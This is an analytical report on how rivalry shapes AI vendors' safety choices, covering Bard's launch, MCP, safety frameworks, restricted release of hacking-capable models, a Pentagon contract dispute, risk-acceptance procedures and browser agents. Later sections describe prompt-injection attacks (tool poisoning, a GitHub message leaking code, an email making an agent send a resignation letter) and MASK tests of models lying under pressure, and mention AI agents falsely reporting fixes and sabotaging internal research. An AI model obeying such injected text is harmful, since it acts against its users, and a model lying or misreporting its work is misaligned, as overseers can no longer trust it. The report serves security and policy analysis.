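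The presentation is unusually good evidence that a rival's release can lead a company to loosen its safety process, because it described the process itself and came when Google was openly trying to catch up. There is much less evidence of harm. Google still put Bard behind a waiting list, and no public record identifies a dangerous fault that the old reviews would have caught and the new ones missed.

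Google's haste had one visible cost. Its parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first advertisement. Investors could punish that mistake because anyone could check it, whereas a hidden security flaw would probably not have moved the share price.

### A standard for connecting models to tools

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It is a shared format that lets an AI application get a list of the tools offered by an outside program, called a server, and then use them. A server might search a company's files or book a meeting. Connecting 10 AI applications to 50 services could take 500 separate pieces of software without a shared format, but only 60 with one, because each application and each service needs only its own.

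Anthropic made the protocol free for anyone to use, and developers wrote large numbers of servers for it. OpenAI announced support on March 26, 2025, four months after publication. Google followed in April and Microsoft in May. They adopted the protocol because each new server made it more useful to every vendor that supported it, and a rival format would have started without any servers.

Security came later, much as Anderson's argument would predict. The first version had no standard way for a remote server to check who was connecting to it, so each developer had to devise one or go without. The revision dated March 26, 2025, the day of OpenAI's announcement, added an optional method based on OAuth, which lets people give one website limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. A June revision required applications to specify which server an access token was for,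 which makes it harder for a malicious server to steal a token and use it elsewhere.

These changes do not solve the protocol's hardest problem, prompt injection. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated one form, "tool poisoning," in which a server's developer hides an instruction in the description of a tool. The model reads the description, while the user typically sees only the tool's name. The next month the company demonstrated another form, using a public message on GitHub, the code-sharing site, to make an AI agent leak private code. Better identity checks would not have stopped the second attack, because the agent had permission to read the code.

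Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for starting simply, because many early servers ran on the user's own computer, where checking the identity of a remote visitor matters less. In December 2025 it also handed control of the standard to a new foundation that it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A shared protocol leaves all vendors with the same weakness until they adopt the same fix, but it can improve security once they do.

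### The first safety framework

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, established the if-then form that the industry uses for safety promises. The idea drew on work by ARC Evals, the research group now called METR. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

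Governments then set the expectation that other companies would follow this example. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, but the promise gave latecomers such as Meta and xAI a target date and a model to follow.

Other vendors could easily follow Anthropic with frameworks of their own, because a framework takes little work to write and restricts a company only when one of its models approaches a threshold the company chose itself. Having a framework also let a vendor answer a question that officials and large customers had begun to ask. Once Anthropic had published one, vendors without a framework had to explain why.

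As a result, outsiders can now see more, and legislators gained a working example. But other firms copied the form of the commitments more reliably than their strictness. They also copied competitor clauses, and may copy the looser terms that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, as Williams and Freund fear.

### Restricted release of models that can hack

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its most capable new model, Mythos, on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model for defensive work. These included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, whose software is very widely used. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's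 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic thereby set a precedent of giving defenders such a model before the public. OpenAI had already begun vetting users in February through Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked the identity of security professionals before giving them fuller use of its models. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer security requests. It planned to admit thousands of people, whereas Anthropic had restricted access much more tightly. OpenAI therefore quickly followed the same principle but competed by offering access to more customers.

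In November, Anthropic later announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that it would offer one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

Holding a model back costs a vendor less than it appears to if the vetted customers are also the richest ones, and a safety measure that attracts customers can spread without an agreement among rivals. Holding a model back can also bring political benefits. The government had banned Anthropic's products in February, but ten days after the Glasswing announcement Amodei had what the company described as productive talks about Mythos with senior White House officials. The district court cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA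 had begun deploying Mythos.

How much this improves safety depends on what defenders do with their head start. Open-weight developers are only about half a year behind in hacking ability, and they cannot restrict a model once its weights are public. After that, nearly anyone could exploit the flaws that remain. The early record is poor. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to software maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some repairs may be missing from the ledger, but fixing flaws is clearly the bottleneck, and a longer delay before general release would help only if maintainers could use the time.

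### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

The clearest dispute over terms was between Anthropic and a customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Until February 2026 it was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, so Anthropic's contract was the first to set terms for using one there. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

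In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." The district court found that Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but refused to drop two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every AI contract. Mowshowitz calls the wording "highly unusual" in *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

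#### Who accepted first

xAI did, by February 19. A senior official said that one of Anthropic's three rivals had accepted the standard at any level of classification, and a source identified it as xAI in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). One person involved admitted that the public dispute also helped the Pentagon in its negotiations with the other three companies. Four days later Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) confirmed that xAI had signed, and reported that the Pentagon was speeding up its talks with Google and OpenAI.

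The Pentagon's access to other vendors mattered immediately. On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that its concerns were "understandable" but that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

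This account, which the district court treated as undisputed, is rare direct evidence of competition weakening a vendor's position on safety. The evidence has a limit, because officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, so Anthropic had some of the lock-in that Anderson describes. The Pentagon chose to switch despite the difficulty and gave itself six months to do so.

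Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

#### What OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work that same day. The central wording, which OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allows the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes," the phrase Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI listed the same two prohibited uses as Anthropic, plus a third, high-stakes automated decisions, and said it had better means of enforcing them. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters it controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances monitor their use.

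Whether OpenAI undercut Anthropic depends on whether one considers contractual prohibitions or technical control more important. Anthropic's contract had firmer prohibitions, but the district court found that the company had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see what the military did with Claude. OpenAI kept technical control but accepted looser wording. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," so the clause prohibits nothing where none of these requires it. OpenAI argues that the contract ties the Pentagon to today's laws and policies, even if they change. The published passage cites one weapons directive by date but elsewhere refers only to "applicable law."

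Customers had some influence on the result. The Decoder reported that users rallied behind Anthropic and made the Claude app the most popular in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. Under this pressure, OpenAI published the contract details. On March 2 it announced an amendment prohibiting deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles clearer, but the speed of the change suggests that the backlash helped bring it about.

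OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. Google's terms two months later were apparently weaker. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google had accepted "all lawful use" and, according to The Information, had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters story quoting a passage from the contract that gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, though Reuters could not verify the passage.

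| Company | Response to "all lawful" use | Control that the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Accepted by February 19 | None made public |
| Anthropic | Refused on February 26 | Two contractual prohibitions, in its earlier contract |
| OpenAI | Accepted on February 27, with added wording | Cloud-only use, its own filters, cleared staff |
| Google | Accepted in late April | Reportedly no veto, and filters that the government can have adjusted |

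On May 1, ten weeks after xAI's acceptance became known, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use." In its release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the department said it would build systems that prevent "AI vendor lock." The Pentagon was protecting itself against the dependence that had given Anthropic its bargaining power, so a vendor that objects to a use in future will be easier to replace.

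The public cannot judge how much protection remains. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, complained that the department had released "no meaningful information" about the safeguards in these contracts. The safety consequence so far is therefore a change in who sets the limits on military use. Congress and the Pentagon's own policies now set most of them, and the vendors that still have a say depend on technical controls that outsiders can't inspect.

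#### The lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. One of the laws defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system. Lin found no evidence of such a danger, since Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. She also noted that, a day after the formal designation, a Pentagon official had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. She struck down the designation under that law and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

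On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the parallel designation, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. This is a different danger from the one Lin dismissed, because a model could refuse a task even if its maker had no access to it.

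On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because, since 2018, it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases.

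Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's terms. The courts can stop the government from punishing a company for refusing, but they can't make the government buy from that company. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor.

The punishment makes it hard to say how much competition contributed to the outcome. Google signed after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so fear of the government may have mattered as much as fear of losing business to xAI. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost sales. In its share filing, the company also warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, Nolan reports. Refusing was expensive, but Anthropic had other customers and survived. Its revenue grew several times over in the same period, and it completed a record share offering.

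### Why rivals copied some terms and undercut others

The table sorts the cases by the direction in which the first mover pushed the standard of care.

| First move | Direction | Response of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 2022 | Lowered | Google followed in under four months |
| xAI accepts "all lawful" military use, 2026 | Lowered | OpenAI followed in about a week with added controls, Google in about ten weeks with fewer |
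| Anthropic publishes MCP, 2024 | Lowered at first, later raised | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft followed within six months |
| Anthropic publishes a safety framework, 2023 | Raised | OpenAI followed in three months and most others within about two years |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, 2026 | Raised | OpenAI offered wider vetted access in a week; open-weight developers did not restrict their models |
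| Anthropic limits military use by contract, from 2024 | Raised | xAI undercut it; OpenAI kept similar limits in looser wording |

Higher standards sometimes spread as fast as lower ones. OpenAI matched the safety framework about as quickly as Google matched ChatGPT. The potential loss from not following seems to have mattered more than whether the standard was higher or lower. Google stood to lose its search business, and a vendor without MCP would have lost access to thousands of tools. In those cases customers or developers were already moving, so managers did not have to guess at the loss.

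Higher standards spread when they were easy to adopt or when important customers or officials wanted them. Safety frameworks were easy to adopt, and governments asked for them. Restricted release appealed to security teams and officials. Anthropic's limits on military use had neither advantage, since the only customer for classified military work objected to them and could find another supplier. Several vendors released AI browsers despite a known weakness to prompt injection. As with ChatGPT, the rewards of being early were visible and the losses fell mainly on users.

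Rivals were also more likely to copy something they could adapt. OpenAI could write its own thresholds and choose its own vetted defenders, so it could follow Anthropic without being exactly as cautious. A first mover that wants rivals to match its strictness as well as its format probably needs a regulator or a large customer to require that strictness. However, these are only a few prominent cases, and people remember first movers mainly when others followed them.

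### First movers that set no terms

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, two weeks before ChatGPT. It generated confident-sounding nonsense with invented references, and Meta withdrew the public version after three days. Although Meta acted before OpenAI, Galactica did not set the terms for other firms, because a product has to keep its users before it can lock them in or shape what they expect.

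OpenAI was also early with tools. It introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, twenty months before MCP, and Microsoft promised to support the same format. Too few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Anthropic entered this market later and still set its standard with MCP, which is evidence against a simple theory of first-mover advantage. Models had become much better at using tools by the time MCP arrived, and developers could use MCP with any vendor's model.

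A firm that holds back first can also fail to set the terms for others. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. Two graduate students produced their own version that August with about $50,000 of computing, and OpenAI released the original in November. Withholding the model achieved little once others could build the same thing cheaply, although it gave OpenAI some time to study misuse.

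Anthropic's first act of restraint had even less effect on its rivals. The company says it had an early version of Claude working in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. It told the public only later, so no customer or official could ask OpenAI to do the same, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

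## Who decides that a security risk is acceptable, and by what steps

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and Anthropic held back an early version of Claude, people inside each company had to judge how much risk was acceptable. AI vendors follow much of the standard procedure that security managers use for such judgments, but at several steps a rival's progress can change the result.

### The standard procedure

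ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard on managing information security risks, describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who might attack, what weakness they would use and what they could damage.
2. Estimate how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do.
3. Choose safeguards.
4. Estimate the residual risk.
5. Ask the "risk owner," the person accountable for that risk, to accept it.
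6. Monitor the risk and review the decision.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes similar guidance for government computer systems but is stricter about approval. A senior official must sign the approval, can't delegate the decision, and either sets an end date for it or relies on continuous monitoring. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI follows much the same order. A template that METR (2025) based on the code starts with identifying risks, then moves to analyzing them, and ends with a "risk acceptance determination."

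Here is how a company might record one such decision. The product, the people and the numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Tally, an AI assistant that reads emailed invoices and prepares payments for 5,000 small businesses |
| Threat | A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling Tally to replace a supplier's bank details with the fraudster's |
| Risk without safeguards | 60 successful frauds a year at $20,000 each, or $1.2 million |
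| Safeguards | A filter for hidden text, and a phone call to the supplier before any payment to a new account |
| Residual risk | 3 frauds a year, or $60,000, which customers bear |
| Limit | The head of payments may accept up to $100,000 a year; above that, the chief executive decides |
| Decision | Dana Ruiz, head of payments, accepts the risk on March 2 |
| Review | September 2, or immediately after a third fraud or any change in how Tally makes payments |

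Suppose a competitor now launches an assistant that pays new suppliers without a phone call, and Tally's customers start to complain about theirs. The filter alone stops 70% of the frauds. Dropping the call would therefore leave 18 frauds a year, or $360,000, and Ruiz would have to ask the chief executive. She could avoid asking in several ways:

- She could get the limit raised to $400,000, which changes the definition of the threshold.
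- She could argue that customers who left for the competitor would face the same fraud there, which compares the risk with one that a rival already creates.
- She could accept the filter supplier's claim that it stops 95% of frauds without testing it, which lowers the standard of evidence.
- She could drop the call now and test the filter after the busy season, which changes the date.

Any of these might be reasonable in some circumstances, and all of them would leave the form correctly filled in.

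Ruiz can at least count past frauds, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted pandemics. Vendors therefore mostly test what a model can do and treat dangerous abilities as a sign that the risk has risen.

### OpenAI's reports and the people who judge them

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. Each test has a score, set in advance, that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

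A model over the threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, the residual risk, and any weaknesses in the information. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes. The chief executive makes the final decision but can delegate it, and NIST's guidance would not allow that delegation.

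OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't stop a release, and under the framework it has no power to "filibuster." The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, which the board can reverse.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from 2025, predicts that neither the group nor the board would successfully object if the leadership wanted to go ahead. The best-known test of the board's power partly supports this prediction. Directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The dispute was about his candor with the board, not a particular release. Still, a board will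 find it hard to overrule a chief executive if another company is ready to hire the staff.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish a summary that covers the scope and results of its tests, its reasons for releasing the model and, if the model is above a High threshold, the safeguards. It can redact the summary, and it decides when a release warrants outside testing. Employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public when its leadership rejects a recommendation.

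Competition could most easily influence these decisions unnoticed through the standard of evidence. Fortune reported that, before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model with more than "medium risk." The current test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One criticism in the 2025 commentary is that this phrase could describe the right standard for any dangerous ability and doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be. An executive worried about a competitor's launch could accept weaker evidence than last time without breaking the rule. The pace of releases also affects the evidence. OpenAI says it needs automated tests partly because it now releases models more often.

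### What OpenAI added for EU law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, makes parts of this procedure more exact. It divides dangerous abilities into tiers and requires a safety margin when OpenAI decides whether to accept a residual risk. As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. This answers some of the criticism about evidence, but OpenAI still chooses the size of the margin.

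The framework also requires OpenAI to reassess a risk it has accepted if it has reasonable grounds to think that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined its case for accepting that risk. It must then update its report on the model as appropriate. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exemption makes sense if the new model replaces the old one, but a company competing to release models quickly could use it repeatedly while older models stay on sale.

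For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees these risks. The framework doesn't specify a power for that board to block a release, and it refers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI makes such decisions. Under the EU code, the reports also go to the European Commission's AI Office, so a regulator can see more than the public.

### Anthropic's two signatures

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with releases and further development. The policy requires both to approve but doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

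The executives send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the report and the internal criticism, so these two bodies ordinarily learn of a decision after the executives have made it. The trust can demand an outside review and has to approve the reviewers. It also elects most of the board, which gives it considerable indirect power over a chief executive who ignores it.

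The exception is that the board and the trust must first approve any decision that rests heavily on a comparison with rivals. This adds a check where competition is most likely to distort the judgment. However, the people who write the report also judge how heavily the decision rests on that comparison.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full text of each Risk Report, and any of them could object if the public version left out something important. Outsiders see a redacted version, and Anthropic must disclose each redaction. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

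Anthropic must publish a risk analysis between its periodic Risk Reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analyzed for risk. Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, the evidence must amount to a "strong argument," a phrase about as open to interpretation as OpenAI's. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that the policy's central principle is trust, because its wording is flexible and Anthropic can change it at any time. He still considers the points at which executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a large advance to be among the most important commitments.

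### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large American vendors also leave the decision to insiders. Google's framework of February 2025 required a response plan when a model came close to a threshold, and internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council had to approve the plan. Microsoft's framework from the same month gave the decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who had to consider whether a model's benefits outweighed its residual risk. Meta's framework left the decision to "senior-level decision-makers," who reviewed the findings of internal and external researchers. None of the three frameworks gave an outsider a veto, and the public mostly saw the framework and what the company chose to report about each model.

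xAI is the least specific about who decides. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2026) assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular risks but doesn't identify who approves a release or who could overrule that person. It promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and will document the results, but makes no general promise to publish them.

xAI's text on how it judges residual risk contains two consecutive sentences that appear word for word in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a month earlier. One refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category," which OpenAI's document describes at length, but xAI's contains no such tiers. A vendor can evidently copy a competitor's acceptance procedure without the tiers that would limit its choices.

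### The marginal risk argument

Vendors' most explicit reason for considering rivals in these decisions is marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what others already pose. The basic reasoning is sound, because refusing to give dangerous instructions prevents less harm if anyone can get them from a competitor. xAI applied the idea to individual answers in 2025, when it allowed its models to answer otherwise restricted questions if the information was easy to find on the internet.

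The argument fails when the people at risk wouldn't otherwise have used the competitor's product. Suppose 10% of Tally's customers would leave if Ruiz kept the phone call. There would then be 4.5 frauds a year, 2.7 among the customers who stayed and 1.8 among those who left for the competitor. If she drops the call, everyone stays and there are 18. The competitor's carelessness excuses very little of that increase, because most of the victims would have stayed with Tally and been safe if she had kept the call.

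The argument can hold for each decision and still fail for the industry as a whole. Suppose current models help 10 dangerous people a year. One vendor loosens its safeguards so that the number rises to 12, and reasons that 2 more is a small addition. A second vendor starts from 12, adds another 2, and reasons the same way. After five such decisions the number has doubled to 20, although no vendor accepted an increase of more than 2.

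A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's use of 2021 tools for biology, prevents rivals' releases from changing how a model's risk is rated. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon similarly gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. Meta's 2025 framework was more exposed to rivals' releases because it reserved its "critical" rating for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, this wording could let a model escape that rating because a competitor's model was equally dangerous.

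Fixed baselines also have a drawback, since a vendor may keep blocking legitimate scientists from information long after it has become common. As a compromise, OpenAI fixes the threshold but lets its Safety Advisory Group consider rivals' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, so standards could still loosen gradually at that later step.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is fairly positive about OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, though it doubts that the company will stay more protective than its rivals. A company whose policy gives it an acknowledged way to proceed may find it easier to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's policy similarly promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even if Anthropic's own contribution is small. These promises would at least let outsiders see the total risk while each company argues about its share.

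### xAI's honesty limit

Few vendors have written down a number that a model must meet before release. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) gave one for the risk of losing control of a model, accepting a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK."

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model then gets the same question in a neutral form. If it answers no to the neutral question but yes to the tourist, it has lied.

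Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for its new coding model. xAI released the model anyway, and the card doesn't mention the limit. xAI wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It suggested that the rate might be partly due to its safety training, which taught the model to answer every question that had no clear harmful purpose. It also considered the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking.

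The watchdog AI Lab Watch replied in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit applied to any deployment, with no exception for a model's intended use. That reading of the sentence is correct. Elsewhere in the framework, xAI wrote that a release's benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. That could have justified an exception, but xAI doesn't rely on that passage in the card. It also acknowledges there that the model can serve as a general chat model. Honesty matters in programming too, because an agent may report that it has fixed a fault when it hasn't.

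Yet AI Lab Watch also thought the limit almost worthless. Lying on request has little to do with whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, and a model that suspects it is being tested can behave well until the test ends. A 50% limit would be far too lenient even for a good test. Meeting it would therefore have been poor evidence of safety. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, as concerned both that xAI was violating its policy and that it was "trying to do so quietly."

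Microsoft, a business partner of xAI, warns customers on its catalog page *Grok Code Fast 1* that its own tests found the model less safe than others offered through its Azure Direct service. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports that xAI's next model, Grok 4 Fast, scored 47% on MASK when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't, so it met the limit only when it reasoned.

xAI (2025) kept the number in the version of its framework dated December 30, 2025. The version of June 2026 has no honesty limit and no other numerical standard for accepting a risk, and xAI doesn't explain the removal there. By then, California's law required large developers to follow their published frameworks. Such a law makes a precise promise riskier for a company than a vague one, because a regulator can compare 71.9% with 50% but can't easily show that a risk was "unacceptable." This may not have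 been xAI's motive, but other vendors face the same incentive.

None of these documents mentions competition as a reason for the release. xAI was selling coding models in a crowded market, so commercial pressure is plausible, but the public record contains no direct evidence that it caused the release.

### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers that its next level of security, ASL-3, had to stop. It made the change in version 2.2 of its policy, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

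In that version, Anthropic summarized the standard as meant to keep model weights "highly protected against non-state attackers." Previously, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders," which included employees with access to systems that process the weights.

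One of Anthropic's reasons was that the weapons risk came mainly from many users getting past a model's filters, not from theft of its weights. The other was that the main danger in automated AI research was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard quietly and at the last minute, and that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees the exclusion covered. The number matters because excluding a few dozen engineers would have been a small change, while excluding a large share of the technical staff would have removed much of the standard's value.

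The argument about weapons has another weakness. One employee who stole the weights and posted them online could give everyone an unguarded model, so a single theft could produce the large number of users that worried Anthropic. AI Lab Watch's point about xAI's security claims also applies here: a company that is vulnerable to its own insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because a criminal group can bribe or threaten an employee.

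In Anthropic's defense, it wasn't sure that Opus 4 needed this level of protection. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company adopted the standard early so that it could develop and test the measures before they were needed. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them. Anthropic also publicly explained the change, whereas xAI released a model that exceeded its limit without revising the limit.

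Anthropic could instead have kept the wider standard, admitted any shortfall and described its temporary measures. Version 2.2 allowed for a model that needed ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, provided that the company acted promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. The documents don't show whether Anthropic's security would have failed the wider standard, which was evidently demanding. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has emphasized how much effort the ASL-3 protections took.

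Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The two people who decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate can therefore propose an easier standard, although they can't adopt it alone. No public evidence links the May 2025 change to a particular competitor. The timing is equally consistent with pressure from an approaching launch and with the company finding a flaw in its standard once it had to apply it.

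## Releasing AI agents with a known and unsolved security flaw

Companies usually accept security risks in private, but AI vendors announced that their products were vulnerable to prompt injection, published figures on how often attacks succeed, and released the products anyway. The clearest examples are AI agents that work in a web browser, where they can read email, fill in forms and buy things through the user's accounts.

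### How hidden text can redirect an agent

A language model receives the vendor's rules, the user's request, and any page or email the agent has opened as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to put the user's request ahead of anything on a web page. But the model learns this priority from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it, so an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

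Database developers once had a similar problem, because a visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. They solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, partly because users want agents to act on what they read. An agent told to do what Maria asks in her email has to follow the instructions in it. An attacker's instructions can look just like Maria's, and the text alone may not show who has the authority to give them. This is roughly why experts call the risk "a feature not a bug" in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025).

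The damage an attack can cause depends on what the agent is allowed to do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker discovered. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. An agent that couldn't read the inbox, or couldn't send email, could not have done this.

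Browser agents are especially exposed because they read a lot of content and can take many different actions. Anthropic points out that any page, embedded document, advertisement or script may carry an attack.

Developers can make an agent much safer by removing its access to private data, to untrusted text or to any means of sending information out. In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a less drastic design called CaMeL. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone, another reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools, and ordinary software controls where the data may go. This design provides security guarantees, but the agent struggles with tasks whose steps depend on what it reads, like the one in Maria's email.

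The unsolved problem is specific to agents that can visit any website, use their owners' accounts and decide their next step from what they find there. Vendors chose to sell such agents although nobody knows how to fully protect them.

### The launches

In October 2024, Anthropic offered developers a model that could operate a computer, with a warning about prompt injection. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent for subscribers paying $200 a month. The products in the table came out from July onward.

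| Product | Release | What the vendor said about prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet | July 9, 2025, for subscribers paying $200 a month; October 2, free for everyone | Published a detailed account of its defenses in October |
| Anthropic's Claude for Chrome | August 26, 2025, for 1,000 testers; December 18, in beta for all paid plans | Published attack rates with the first release |
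| OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas | October 21, 2025, for Mac users | Its security chief called the problem "unsolved" the next day |
| Microsoft's Windows agents | November 2025, for people testing preview versions | Warned that an attack could steal data or install malware |
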